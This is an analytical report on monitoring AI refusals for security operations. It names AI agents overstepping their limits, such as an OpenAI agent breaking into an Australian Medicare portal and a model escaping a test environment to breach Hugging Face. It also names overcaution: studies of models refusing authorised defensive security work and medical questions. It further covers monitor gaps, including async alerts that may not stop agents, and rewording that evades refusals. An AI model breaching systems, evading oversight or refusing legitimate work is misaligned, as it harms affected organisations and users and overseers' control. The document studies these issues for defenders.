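According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company introduced the alerts with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, as part of its misalignment monitoring. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* says they are meant to catch agents that may have misread their instructions while opening or moving sensitive data or making destructive changes. OpenAI's own agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, but the changelog doesn't connect the launch to those break-ins.

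OpenAI delivers an alert in two steps. It sends a webhook that contains only the alert's ID, and the customer's software then uses an authorised key to fetch the rest. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* lists nine fields:

| Field | Contents | What the customer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| `id`, `object` | The alert's ID and a fixed label marking it as a safety alert | |
| `created_at` | When OpenAI created the alert | When the agent acted |
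| `model` | The model involved | |
| `request_id`, `response_id` | References to the API call | Which user was involved |
| `error_type` | Possibly unintended data transfer, data access or destructive activity, or "other" | Which data and which tool |
| `reason` | A "customer-safe" description, or null | Almost everything else |
| `request_paused` | Whether OpenAI managed to register a block | Whether the agent stopped |

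The `reason` field adds very little because OpenAI derives it from `error_type`. In the published example, it only turns the code for data access into an English phrase. *Retrieve a safety alert* doesn't define "customer-safe" or explain why customers can't have more detail. The request ID is more useful, because the payroll company can match it to its own logs and find the user, the prompt and any files the agent opened.

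The `request_paused` field is easy to misread. OpenAI runs this monitoring asynchronously, so the agent keeps working while the monitor reviews its actions. Suppose an employee asks the agent to tidy a shared drive and it starts deleting payroll backups. The monitor flags the deletion, OpenAI registers a block, and the alert arrives with `request_paused` set to true. The backups may already be gone, and the agent may not have stopped. An analyst who took "paused" to mean "contained" could close the incident too early.

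A day without alerts doesn't prove that nothing happened. The monitoring doesn't cover OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, and for some requests in the newer Responses interface, it can send an alert but can't automatically stop the conversation. OpenAI warns that the alerts are not a complete audit history.

A separate webhook covers ChatGPT and Codex workspaces, and only a workspace's owner can set it up. In ChatGPT, the user of a paused agent can usually open the findings and read a full explanation. OpenAI discloses more when it suspects the agent than when it suspects the user. That fits the argument for secrecy, since the user of a confused agent has no obvious reason to evade the monitor. It also makes the sparse `reason` field harder to defend, because an employee using the agent may see more detail than their employer's security team receives.

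### Customers who can't find the prompt

The main drawback of this approach is that it harms deployers that did nothing wrong. Suppose OpenAI suspends the payroll company over suspicious cybersecurity activity and the company never sent safety identifiers. The company can tell from the error code that the problem concerns cybersecurity, but not which requests caused it. At 5,000 model calls a day, it would have to search 35,000 calls to cover one week, and the suspicious ones may have received ordinary answers rather than refusals.

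OpenAI accepts that its cybersecurity checks will sometimes flag legitimate research or defensive work because it is still calibrating them, but it expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic. Customers can appeal to its support team before the seven-day suspension ends. When OpenAI repeatedly blocks harmless requests, it asks for the exact message, the time, the request ID if available and a short description of the task. Someone who saw the block happen can provide these details, but a company suspended because suspicion built up over a week may not know which task to describe.

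OpenAI also vets people in advance through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives approved defenders access to more capable cybersecurity models for authorised work. This means OpenAI checks who is asking before a refusal happens, which is probably the right time to do it. But the approval covers particular people, projects and models, so it won't help an ordinary office whose assistant triggers a filter once a year.

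Adding request IDs to safety cases would solve much of the problem. However, the list would include some requests that OpenAI flagged but still answered, and a dishonest customer could use it to learn which requests count towards a suspension. OpenAI could limit this risk by giving the IDs only to organisations it has already vetted.

Customers with zero data retention get even less explanation. The `reason` in their safety alerts is null, and OpenAI says it can't explain in detail why it ended one of their chats. This results at least partly from their own request, since a provider that doesn't keep a conversation will struggle to describe it later. OpenAI may be easing the restriction. One version of its reference documentation includes a `detailed_explanation` field that is temporarily available for some of these customers' alerts, although *Retrieve a safety alert* doesn't list it.

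Customers with zero data retention have one advantage on cybersecurity. OpenAI can block their requests individually, so they may know exactly which one failed. They should keep their own copy of the conversation, because they can't count on OpenAI to have one.

### The Medicare delay

When the provider keeps the information, other people also learn of a problem when the provider decides to tell them. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. No refusal was involved. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, hadn't deployed the agent and had no webhook to subscribe to or safety identifier to look up.

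Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was researching medical spending when it got into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its security team documented it. It told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

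The government lost time as well. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, and Services Australia's security team didn't see the email for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Faster notice from OpenAI would have helped, but so would a direct contact on the security team.

OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on 28 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then appeared before a parliamentary inquiry. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information". By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

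A vague warning can waste a security team's time, so it is reasonable to want more facts before sending one. But Services Australia could have checked its own server logs and closed the hole while OpenAI continued to investigate. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Only OpenAI noticed the breach, which supports monitoring by providers but is also a strong reason not to let the provider alone decide when to warn those affected.

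OpenAI has since promised to notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that Anthropic had found no unauthorised access by its models to Australian government websites, and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". The Australian government was considering a legal duty to report such incidents, and both companies said they would welcome one.

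## The case for a record that outsiders can check

As with the Medicare breach, outsiders depend on the companies involved to tell them about refusals. Only the provider and the deployer have logs of them, and either company could alter its own. Suppose the payroll password leaks the day after the six refusals. The payroll company might not want its insurer to learn that it had six warnings. The provider, accused of weak safeguards, might want to show that its model declined every time. An investigator would have to trust one of them. Some people therefore want refusals recorded where neither company can change the record unnoticed.

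### The Grok images

The most detailed proposal for such a record cites a scandal from January 2026, when people were using Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Researchers had found Grok producing thousands of these images an hour (Nolan, 2026, *Fortune*), and xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers. On 14 January, Musk's social network X announced further restrictions to stop Grok from undressing people in photos (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Nine journalists then tested Grok for Reuters, and it still made such images, even when they told it that the person hadn't consented (*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026).

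The journalists could show that the restrictions failed on some prompts, but not how often Grok refused ordinary users or whether it refused more often after 14 January. Even if xAI had published those figures, nobody outside the company could have checked them.

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a way to check them. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Version 02 was out by 30 January, while the Grok scandal was still in the news, and version 04 followed on 24 October.

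### How the record works

Kamimura's scheme has four steps:

1. When a request arrives, the AI system creates a record called an ATTEMPT, before any safety check begins.
2. After handling the request, the system creates exactly one outcome record: DENY if it refused, GENERATE if it produced the content, or ERROR if something broke. The outcome includes the ATTEMPT's ID.
3. The system signs each record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then detect a later change.
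4. The system registers each signed record with a transparency service, which keeps an append-only log, meaning one that accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. The service returns a receipt proving that the record is in the log.

Signing and registration follow SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), an architecture that the IETF published in June 2026. For the last of the six payroll requests, the two records might look like this, with shortened IDs and the time as a date:

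```json
[
  {
    "event-type": "ATTEMPT",
    "event-id": "a-0006",
    "timestamp": "2026-11-12T09:14:05Z",
    "issuer": "urn:example:staff-assistant",
    "prompt-hash": "sha256:4c1e...",
    "input-type": "text"
  },
  {
    "event-type": "DENY",
    "event-id": "d-0006",
    "timestamp": "2026-11-12T09:14:07Z",
    "issuer": "urn:example:staff-assistant",
    "attempt-id": "a-0006"
  }
]
```

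These are all the required fields. The order of the records matters because a company that logged requests only after deciding on them could leave out the awkward ones. If it registers the ATTEMPT before deciding, a missing outcome is visible.

The record contains a hash of the prompt, and Kamimura forbids storing the prompt itself. The rule's stated purpose is to keep harmful material out of the audit log, so the payroll company could probably keep a separate, restricted copy of the conversation its analysts need, even though a literal reading would forbid it.

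To verify one refusal, an auditor checks both signatures and both receipts, then confirms that the IDs match and that the DENY isn't dated before the ATTEMPT.

### What the count can detect

Kamimura calls the main check the completeness invariant. Every registered ATTEMPT must have exactly one outcome, so the totals must satisfy:

ATTEMPT = DENY + GENERATE + ERROR

Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests, refuses 40, answers 955 and fails on 5. The outcomes add up to 1,000, so the log balances. The table shows how the check handles several faults.

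| What happened | ATTEMPT | DENY | GENERATE | ERROR | Balances? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system logged everything correctly | 1,000 | 40 | 955 | 5 | Yes |
| Three answers have no outcome record | 1,000 | 40 | 952 | 5 | No, three short |
| The system never logged three extra requests | 1,000 | 40 | 955 | 5 | Yes |
| Someone deleted one ATTEMPT and its GENERATE | 999 | 40 | 954 | 5 | Yes |
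| The system recorded one answer as a refusal | 1,000 | 41 | 954 | 5 | Yes |
| The system recorded six prose refusals as answers | 1,000 | 34 | 961 | 5 | Yes |

Of the five faults, the count detects only missing outcomes. A missing outcome may not be a fault, since the request could still be running or waiting for a human reviewer. Kamimura asks operators to document how long outcomes normally take, so an auditor can tell when one is overdue. The auditor also has to match the records one by one, because an ATTEMPT with two outcomes and another with none would cancel out in the totals.

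The append-only log helps an auditor detect deletions. If the auditor gets the full set of records from the transparency service instead of from the company, a pair deleted from the company's copy will still be there. This works only if the pair was registered before it was deleted. In the lightest setup Kamimura suggests, a system registers its records once a day, which leaves hours when a record can be removed before it is registered. The strictest setup registers them within seconds and uses several transparency services.

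An unlogged request leaves no trace, but outsiders could catch some omissions by sending 20 unusual prompts and searching the log for their hashes. If only 17 turned up, the operator would need to account for the other three. The Reuters journalists could have run this test on Grok if xAI had kept such a log. Testers would need permission to search the log, and they would need to know exactly what text the system hashes, since changing a single character produces a different hash.

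The last row of the table matters most for the payroll case. Software without a refusal detector may well record a refusal in ordinary text as GENERATE. If the software does have a detector, the detector's mistakes go into the signed log. Falling back to a second model causes a similar problem, because the rule allows only one outcome, and recording GENERATE for the second model's answer would hide the first model's refusal. Treating each model's run as a separate ATTEMPT would keep the refusal in the log.

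Kamimura openly acknowledges most of these limits. In August, version 03 still said that recording the ATTEMPT first "prevents" selective logging. Version 04 corrects this to the much narrower claim that recording it first makes selective logging detectable among registered ATTEMPTs.

The scheme's trust assumptions are a bigger problem. Kamimura expects the AI system to log events but allows that it may have bugs or be compromised. This fits a provider with unreliable software better than one that wants to deceive a regulator. The scheme also fails if the provider and the transparency service collude. Secure hardware that attests to what software is running could make cheating harder, but Kamimura notes that it wouldn't by itself establish that the system logged every request.

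An accurate log could have shown whether Grok's refusals rose after 14 January, but not how many of the generated images were abusive, because a GENERATE record doesn't describe the content. The record may include a hash of the output, which would let an investigator with the original image file prove that Grok had made it. This wouldn't work with a copy that a social network had compressed, because the copy would have a different hash. A DENY record proves only that the system recorded a refusal at a certain time, and the refused request could have been harmless, such as one for an anatomy diagram.

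### Using the records in a SOC

With only the required fields, the payroll company's SOC would learn that its assistant refused something at 9:14. The prompt's hash wouldn't reveal the subject, and six rewordings of the same request would produce six unrelated hashes.

An ATTEMPT can optionally include a session ID and a hash identifying the user, and a DENY can optionally include a category, a confidence score and a written reason. With these, the SOC could count refusals per account and look up the employee in its own records. The sample category list is a poor fit, though, because its 11 entries mostly concern abusive images, violence, hate and copyright, and none covers stolen credentials, malware or prompt injection. The payroll requests would go under "OTHER" unless the company added its own category, which Kamimura allows.

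Hashed prompts, like hashed email addresses, are also vulnerable to dictionary attacks. Anyone who can read the log could hash likely questions, such as "What is the payroll database password?", and look for matches. Kamimura suggests access controls, rate limits and deleting records after a time, but these also make the log less open to outsiders. Timestamps and session IDs can reveal when people use the system, even if nobody recovers a prompt.

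A company that already sends refusals to its SIEM would gain little in day-to-day detection, since its own event can hold more detail than the signed record. The signed record is more useful after a break-in. An intruder with administrator access could delete the six refusals from the company's logs, but the registered copies would survive. An investigator could also check whether anyone had edited the saved conversation by hashing it and comparing the result with the registered hash. Both the surviving copies and the hash check would help in a court case or an insurance dispute.

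### Signed records of staged attacks

Kamimura's scheme records how a system handled real requests. In *Refusal Transparency*, Sabey (2026) proposes something closer to a signed test report for systems that control what AI agents may do. The operator runs a published set of attacks against an isolated, newly built copy of the system and signs the results.

For the payroll company, one attack might have an agent try to give itself access to the payroll database. The report would contain the attack, the exact error the system returned, the full event log, and the name of the event that a successful attack would have produced, perhaps "AccessGranted". Anyone with the operator's public key could check offline that the log is intact and that no "AccessGranted" appears in it. If a safeguard fails, the operator is supposed to record an "unexpected pass" and publish it anyway. A report can therefore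 be valid even though an attack succeeded, so a reader has to check the report's validity and the attack's outcome separately.

A dishonest operator might run the tests once and publish the same event log for years. To prevent this, Sabey has each run start from a new 32-byte value called a seed and calculate the IDs in the event log from it, so an old log won't match a new one. Sabey also recommends deriving each seed from the previous report, which links the reports into a chain. But the operator chooses the first seed and nothing from outside enters the chain, so the operator could still produce a month of reports in one afternoon and release them daily. A seed supplied by the customer would prevent that.

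The draft itself has other limits. The operator vouches for its own tests, and nothing verifies that the tested copy is the version customers use. A report covers only the attacks it contains and doesn't record what happens between runs. Sabey proposes having independent testers sign future reports, which would address the most serious weakness.

A buyer could use these reports to compare agent systems, but a SOC couldn't use them to detect an attack because every attack in them is staged. Quoting the error verbatim is a good idea missing from Kamimura's scheme, where the written reason is optional and may be as vague as "Content policy violation detected".

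### How far the proposals have got

Both drafts are individual submissions meant to be informational, and neither is an IETF standard. Each expires after six months unless its author renews it. Sabey's version 02 will expire on 22 January 2027 and Kamimura's version 04 on 27 April.

Kamimura knows of no outside implementation of the draft. Kamimura's own organisation, the VeritasChain Standards Organization, has published a proof of concept but hasn't assessed it against the draft. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted a package of these records as evidence. Sabey reports that the test format came from a system in production use. Sabey has also published sample reports, some deliberately falsified, that developers can use to test their verification software. Sabey's draft is therefore the more tested of the two, although it is further from what a SOC needs.

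### What European law requires

A company could ignore both proposals unless a law required it to keep such records. The EU's AI Act comes closest, but it does not specifically require companies to log refusals.

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Build systems that can log events | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
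| Keep the logs for at least six months | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates |
| Report serious incidents | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 or the dates above, depending on the reading |
| Track and report serious incidents | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Prevent non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | Providers of systems that could foreseeably produce them | 2 December 2026 |

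The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. These records must help identify risks, support monitoring after a product goes on sale, and let deployers monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the Act lists the minimum a record must contain, including when each use began and ended. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data other high-risk systems should record.

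Refusals could qualify as events that help identify a risk. The CV with hidden instructions in David C's example targets a recruitment system, and systems that screen job applicants are generally high-risk under the Act. If the system repeatedly refused to follow such instructions, its provider would have a good reason to log the refusals. The payroll company's general office assistant probably isn't high-risk, so Article 12 wouldn't apply to it.

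Technical standards may settle what to log. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that an international standard on AI logging and its European counterpart had both advanced but weren't final. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), has a section on identifying events to log, where a requirement to record refusals would fit.

Articles 19 and 26 of the Act require providers and deployers to keep logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the logging and retention duties in July.

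The start date of the reporting duty is less certain. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, a provider has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and two for the most urgent cases, such as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty formally starts on 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats it as already in force for some AI built into regulated products, while the Latvian central bank's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives dates in 2027 and 2028. The bank's reading seems more workable, because the Omnibus also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. A cautious provider would still prepare for August 2026.

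Under either reading, a refusal alone would rarely count as a serious incident. These incidents involve actual harm, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, and a successful refusal usually prevents harm. The six payroll refusals would matter only as part of the history of a later incident.

Separate rules for general-purpose models date from August 2025, with enforcement starting a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says that signatories must report the chain of events and root cause of a serious incident, with the first report due within 2 to 15 days. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that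 the European Commission wants providers to document possible warning signs before an incident, because this information is easily lost. A series of refused requests is a plausible warning sign, so the Commission's position is probably the strongest legal argument for keeping refusal records, although providers still choose which records to keep.

The newest duty responds to the kind of abuse seen with Grok. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale of AI systems that foreseeably produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material and lack adequate safeguards. The Omnibus lists refusal training and abuse detection among the possible safeguards, which should "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the problem. Refusal records could help demonstrate this. A provider would also need to test how many harmful requests got through, because 40 logged refusals would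 be weak evidence of adequate safeguards if another 400 harmful requests had succeeded.

European regulators may not need a public log to see such evidence. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The office can demand information from companies under its supervision, inspect them, and fine them for false or incomplete answers. But the office would still have to decide whether the logs were genuine. Signed records registered at the time of each request would make later changes much easier to detect, and companies could give them to the office without making them public.

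## The case against treating refusals as alerts

Even a complete, signed and tamper-proof refusal log can consist mostly of requests from people doing their jobs. Sceptics argue that most refused requests are harmless, and are refused because the model misjudged them or the provider chose to block the whole subject. If they are right, alerting on refusals would waste analysts' time and cast suspicion on innocent employees. Security staff would be among the first to come under suspicion, because they have to ask about attacks to stop them.

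### Refusals at a cyber defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias*, published in March 2026, provides some of the most direct evidence. Researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, analysed 2,390 conversations, each with one request and one reply, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In this competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Because the exercise was authorised, the researchers counted every refusal as a failure to help a legitimate defender.

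The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The task mattered even more than the model:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (changing settings to make a computer harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained a word such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of the rest. But they were probably reacting to how closely a request as a whole resembled an attack, rather than to a list of forbidden words. When the researchers tried to predict refusals from attack words and claims of authorisation alone, they did little better than guessing. They did much better with embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a whole prompt's meaning.

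Models refused students more often when the students said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or some other sign of authorisation, and 11.6% of the others. The rate reached 50% when a request with such a sign also contained an attack word. The researchers suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign because attackers often make them.

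Students may have been more likely to explain themselves when a request looked bad. To test this, the researchers had a language model remove the signs of authorisation and then submitted the requests again. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the signs themselves prompted refusals, although the rewriting may have softened other wording too. In one example, a student asked Llama for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, "to train our cyber athletes". Llama refused, but it answered a version that asked for the same program to improve "our skills".

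An analyst who found the first version in a log would see someone trying to get into every application on the network. What the student said was true, but an intruder could easily have given the same explanation.

The refusal rates are probably too high, because the researchers' pattern-matching software over-counted refusals. In a sample of 200 replies, it flagged 50% as refusals, while human annotators flagged only 35%. For example, it counted any reply containing "could be used for" as a refusal, so the rate for malware analysis may be especially inflated.

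The sample also provides little evidence about ordinary users, because it covers students who were under attack in a contest, used models from 2024 and asked almost entirely about security. The data include no requests from attackers, so they can't be used to estimate what share of a company's refusals come from attacks, but they do show that authorised security work can produce a lot of refusals.

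### Newer models and real investigations

Newer models still refuse some legitimate security work. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an essay for Cisco's security research group Talos, reports that Hugging Face asked its main cloud-hosted model to help investigate, and the model refused. Hugging Face lost time switching to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. A SOC that alerted on every refusal would have received an alert about its own investigators during the break-in.

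This is one incident in an opinion piece, but tests of coding agents support the same conclusion. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 89 programming and system administration tasks, with three attempts at each task under each of three security policies. The providers' safeguards refused something in 98 of the 9,612 attempts, all on 16 of the tasks, including one that involved a vulnerable secret and another on protein design. Refusals were also partly random, since a provider sometimes blocked one attempt and let an identical one continue.

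Under the strictest security policy in that experiment, agents repeatedly ran into blocked websites, read-only folders and missing administrator rights, which a security team might well find suspicious. But the safeguards intervened in 29 attempts under that policy and 28 with no restrictions. They intervened in 41 under the middle policy, mostly because of one model. Refusals depended mainly on the subject of the task, and hardly at all on whether the agent kept hitting barriers.

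Whether a model refuses can also depend on how a request is worded, which can help attackers. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to search a company's cloud storage for files with names like "password", download them and clear the logs. Three leading models refused when the request opened with an openly malicious statement, but complied when it had a different opening. An alert based on refusals would miss the second version, even though it asked for the same actions.

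### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Some refusals of harmless requests are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Under this "safety margin", a request has to look clearly safe to be allowed, which makes a dangerous one less likely to get through. Anthropic made the margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It then added a classifier to stop a newly reported way around the safeguards, knowing that this would block more routine coding and debugging.

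A provider that wants to prevent serious cyberattacks may reasonably block 100 harmless questions to stop one dangerous answer, especially when a weaker model can answer the harmless ones. But if every refusal raises an alert, a SOC analyst has to spend time on all 101.

Anthropic also lists security work that its classifiers are not meant to block, including log analysis, SOC work, incident response and malware reverse engineering, and says any blocks on this work are likely to be false positives. Anthropic does intend Fable 5 to block much penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems, because only the context separates a legitimate test from a real attack. This partly supports telling the deployer about these blocks, since it knows who its testers are. But alerts from the testers would still fill the queue until someone excluded them.

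When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't a false-positive rate, since some of those sessions must have involved real misuse. It also doesn't cover refusals that the model writes in its own words.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but doesn't give the rates. The categories are biology, distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor) and the development of frontier language models. Cybersecurity isn't among them, and Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates there. The payroll company won't benefit much from the accuracy of the three listed categories because it has little reason to worry about any of them.

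Refusals can depend heavily on policy, as biology questions show. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of putting thousands of medical questions to four models in the weeks after Fable 5's launch. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in a set based on the US medical licensing exam and 99.4% in a set on diagnosing rare diseases. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost no questions in either set. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, for a time even the question "What is protein?" made Fable 5 hand over to a weaker model.

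Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that people could start using it for other work, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). An improved classifier, announced on 7 August, cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users of Fable 5.1 could also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

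Suppose a medical publisher moved its staff to Fable 5 in July and alerted on refusals. Its SOC would have seen a lot of apparent misuse that mostly disappeared in August, even though the staff did the same work throughout. Any threshold the SOC set in July would have been wrong a month later.

### How many alerts would be real attacks

Because attackers are rare, most refusals can be false alerts even if a model refuses attackers far more often than it refuses other people. Suppose a company's assistant has 5,000 ordinary users and 5 attackers, each of whom sends 20 requests a week, and the model refuses 1% of the ordinary users' requests and 60% of the attackers' requests.

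Suppose ordinary users send 100,000 requests, of which the model refuses 1,000, and attackers send 100, of which it refuses 60. If the SOC alerts on every refusal, it gets 1,060 alerts, and only 60 of them, about 6%, come from attackers. Security teams call this share precision. Precision is low even though the model is 60 times as likely to refuse a hostile request, because there are 1,000 ordinary requests for every hostile one.

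The rarer attacks are, the larger the share of a detector's alerts that are false. Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson described it for computer break-ins in *The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection*, which *Beyond AUROC* (2026) cites in its study of jailbreak detectors. Tests of other AI security tools show the same pattern. One prompt injection detector in *PIDS-Bench* (2026) has a precision of 89.3% when one message in 10 is an attack, 43.1% when one in 100 is, and 7.0% when one in 1,000 is.

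The company can do much better by alerting on people instead of requests. Suppose the SOC looks only at users with three or more refusals in the week. The chance that an ordinary user reaches three is one minus the chances of having none, one or two:

1 − (0.99²⁰ + 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ + 190 × 0.01² × 0.99¹⁸) ≈ 0.001

The rule flags about 5 of the 5,000 ordinary users. Each attacker can expect 12 refusals, so the rule almost certainly flags all 5 attackers too. The SOC then has about 10 people to check, and about half are attackers.

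A precision of 50% would be good enough for many teams, but that figure depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows how the three-refusal rule performs under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Ordinary users flagged | Attackers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses 1% of ordinary requests | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Same, with one attacker instead of five | 5 | 1 | 17% |
| Model refuses 2% of ordinary requests | 35 | 5 | 12% |
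| Model refuses 4% of ordinary requests | 219 | 5 | 2% |
| Model refuses 1% overall, but 12.2% from a security team of 50 | 26 | 5 | 16% |

The 1% rate is plausible but uncertain. It would fit Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions if a session contained about five requests. But *PGuard* (2026) tested several versions of a new safety classifier on real, harmless text traffic and found that they blocked between 3.69% and 5.05% of queries on average. A company with a filter like that would be close to the 4% row, where the rule is almost useless.

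The basic calculation spreads refusals evenly across ordinary users, but real refusals tend to fall on the same people. The last row of the table accounts for this by giving the security team the refusal rate in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. About 22 of the 26 ordinary users flagged are then on that team, which is only 1% of the staff. The rate in the competition is probably higher than in a normal working week, so this row is closer to a bad case than a typical one.

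Clustering can be so extreme that a tiny average rate hides a very high rate for a few customers. In June 2026, Anthropic planned to limit Fable 5's help with building AI models without telling the user. It withdrew the policy after complaints, and the interventions wouldn't have appeared as refusals. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the policy would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, it would affect at least 30% of their requests.

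Harmless requests that resemble attacks are also a problem for other detectors. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that precision depended as much on the mix of harmless cases as on how rare attacks were. One detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. Buyers therefore have another reason to ask vendors for figures measured on traffic like the buyers' own.

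The assumed gap between 60% and 1% may be too wide for some workplaces. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports tests in which models screened 100 biological sequences standing in for toxins and 100 standing in for harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 of the first group and 37 of the second. Claude Opus 4.8 did better, refusing 71 and 18, but it was still only about four times as likely to refuse a sequence from the first group as one from the second. These were difficult cases, very unlike most office requests. In a biology laboratory, though, a refusal might reveal very little about a person's intentions.

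If the model refused only 10% of hostile requests, the rule would catch one or two of the five attackers. The calculation also assumes that refusals are independent, which isn't true if the application leaves refused messages in the conversation.

### What refusals reveal about employees

False alerts can invade employees' privacy as well as waste time. Models tend to refuse requests about sensitive subjects, including some that people don't want to discuss with their employer.

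Before the August update, Fable 5's biology classifier could block everyday questions about lab results and symptoms. Among the rare-disease questions that Okonkwo and colleagues tested, it was especially likely to block those about severe inherited disorders in children, such as phenylketonuria. If a parent had asked the office assistant about her child's diagnosis, a security log could have shown a "bio" refusal next to her name, which would suggest that something was wrong even if the log left out her question.

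Other refusals could be just as revealing. An employee might ask how to find spyware that a former partner put on her phone, and a cybersecurity classifier might misclassify this as a request to build spyware. Another might ask whether he can delete messages that a court has requested. An analyst could learn from an "Empathy" alert in Tenable's product that a colleague had mentioned suicide.

Anthropic's checks on Fable models also cover files, web search results and content from connected services. Someone who asks for a summary of a long legal file could therefore trigger a refusal because of one paragraph on page 90.

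A refusal alert gives an analyst a reason to read a particular conversation, and the analyst starts out looking for wrongdoing. Even if the analyst closes the case in five minutes, they have read an employee's private question. This loss of privacy can occur without any new data collection, since many companies already keep their employees' prompts.

Employees who know that refusals are treated as alerts may stop asking the model sensitive questions. Some would take their medical questions elsewhere, which might matter little to the company, but it would be worse if they stopped asking about security. Suppose an employee clicks on a link in a strange email and wants to know whether the attached program is dangerous. If she thinks the question could put her under investigation, she may say nothing, and the SOC loses an early report of a real attack. It is unclear how often this would happen,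 but a company could reduce the risk by telling staff what it monitors and what it does with the results.

### Reducing the number of suspects

Supporters of refusal alerts have several replies. The simplest is aggregation, or counting refusals for a group without naming anyone. This protects privacy, but it can also hide attackers. In the example above, the company expects about 1,000 ordinary refusals a week, and one attacker adds only 12, which is less than the typical chance variation of about 30 in either direction.

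Counting refusals in smaller groups makes an attacker easier to detect. A department of 50 people would normally have about 10 refusals a week, so an attacker's 12 extra would more than double the total. The SOC could then ask for permission to look at that department's accounts. If the group is too small, however, the count still identifies people, because everyone in a team of three may be able to guess who asked about a rare disease.

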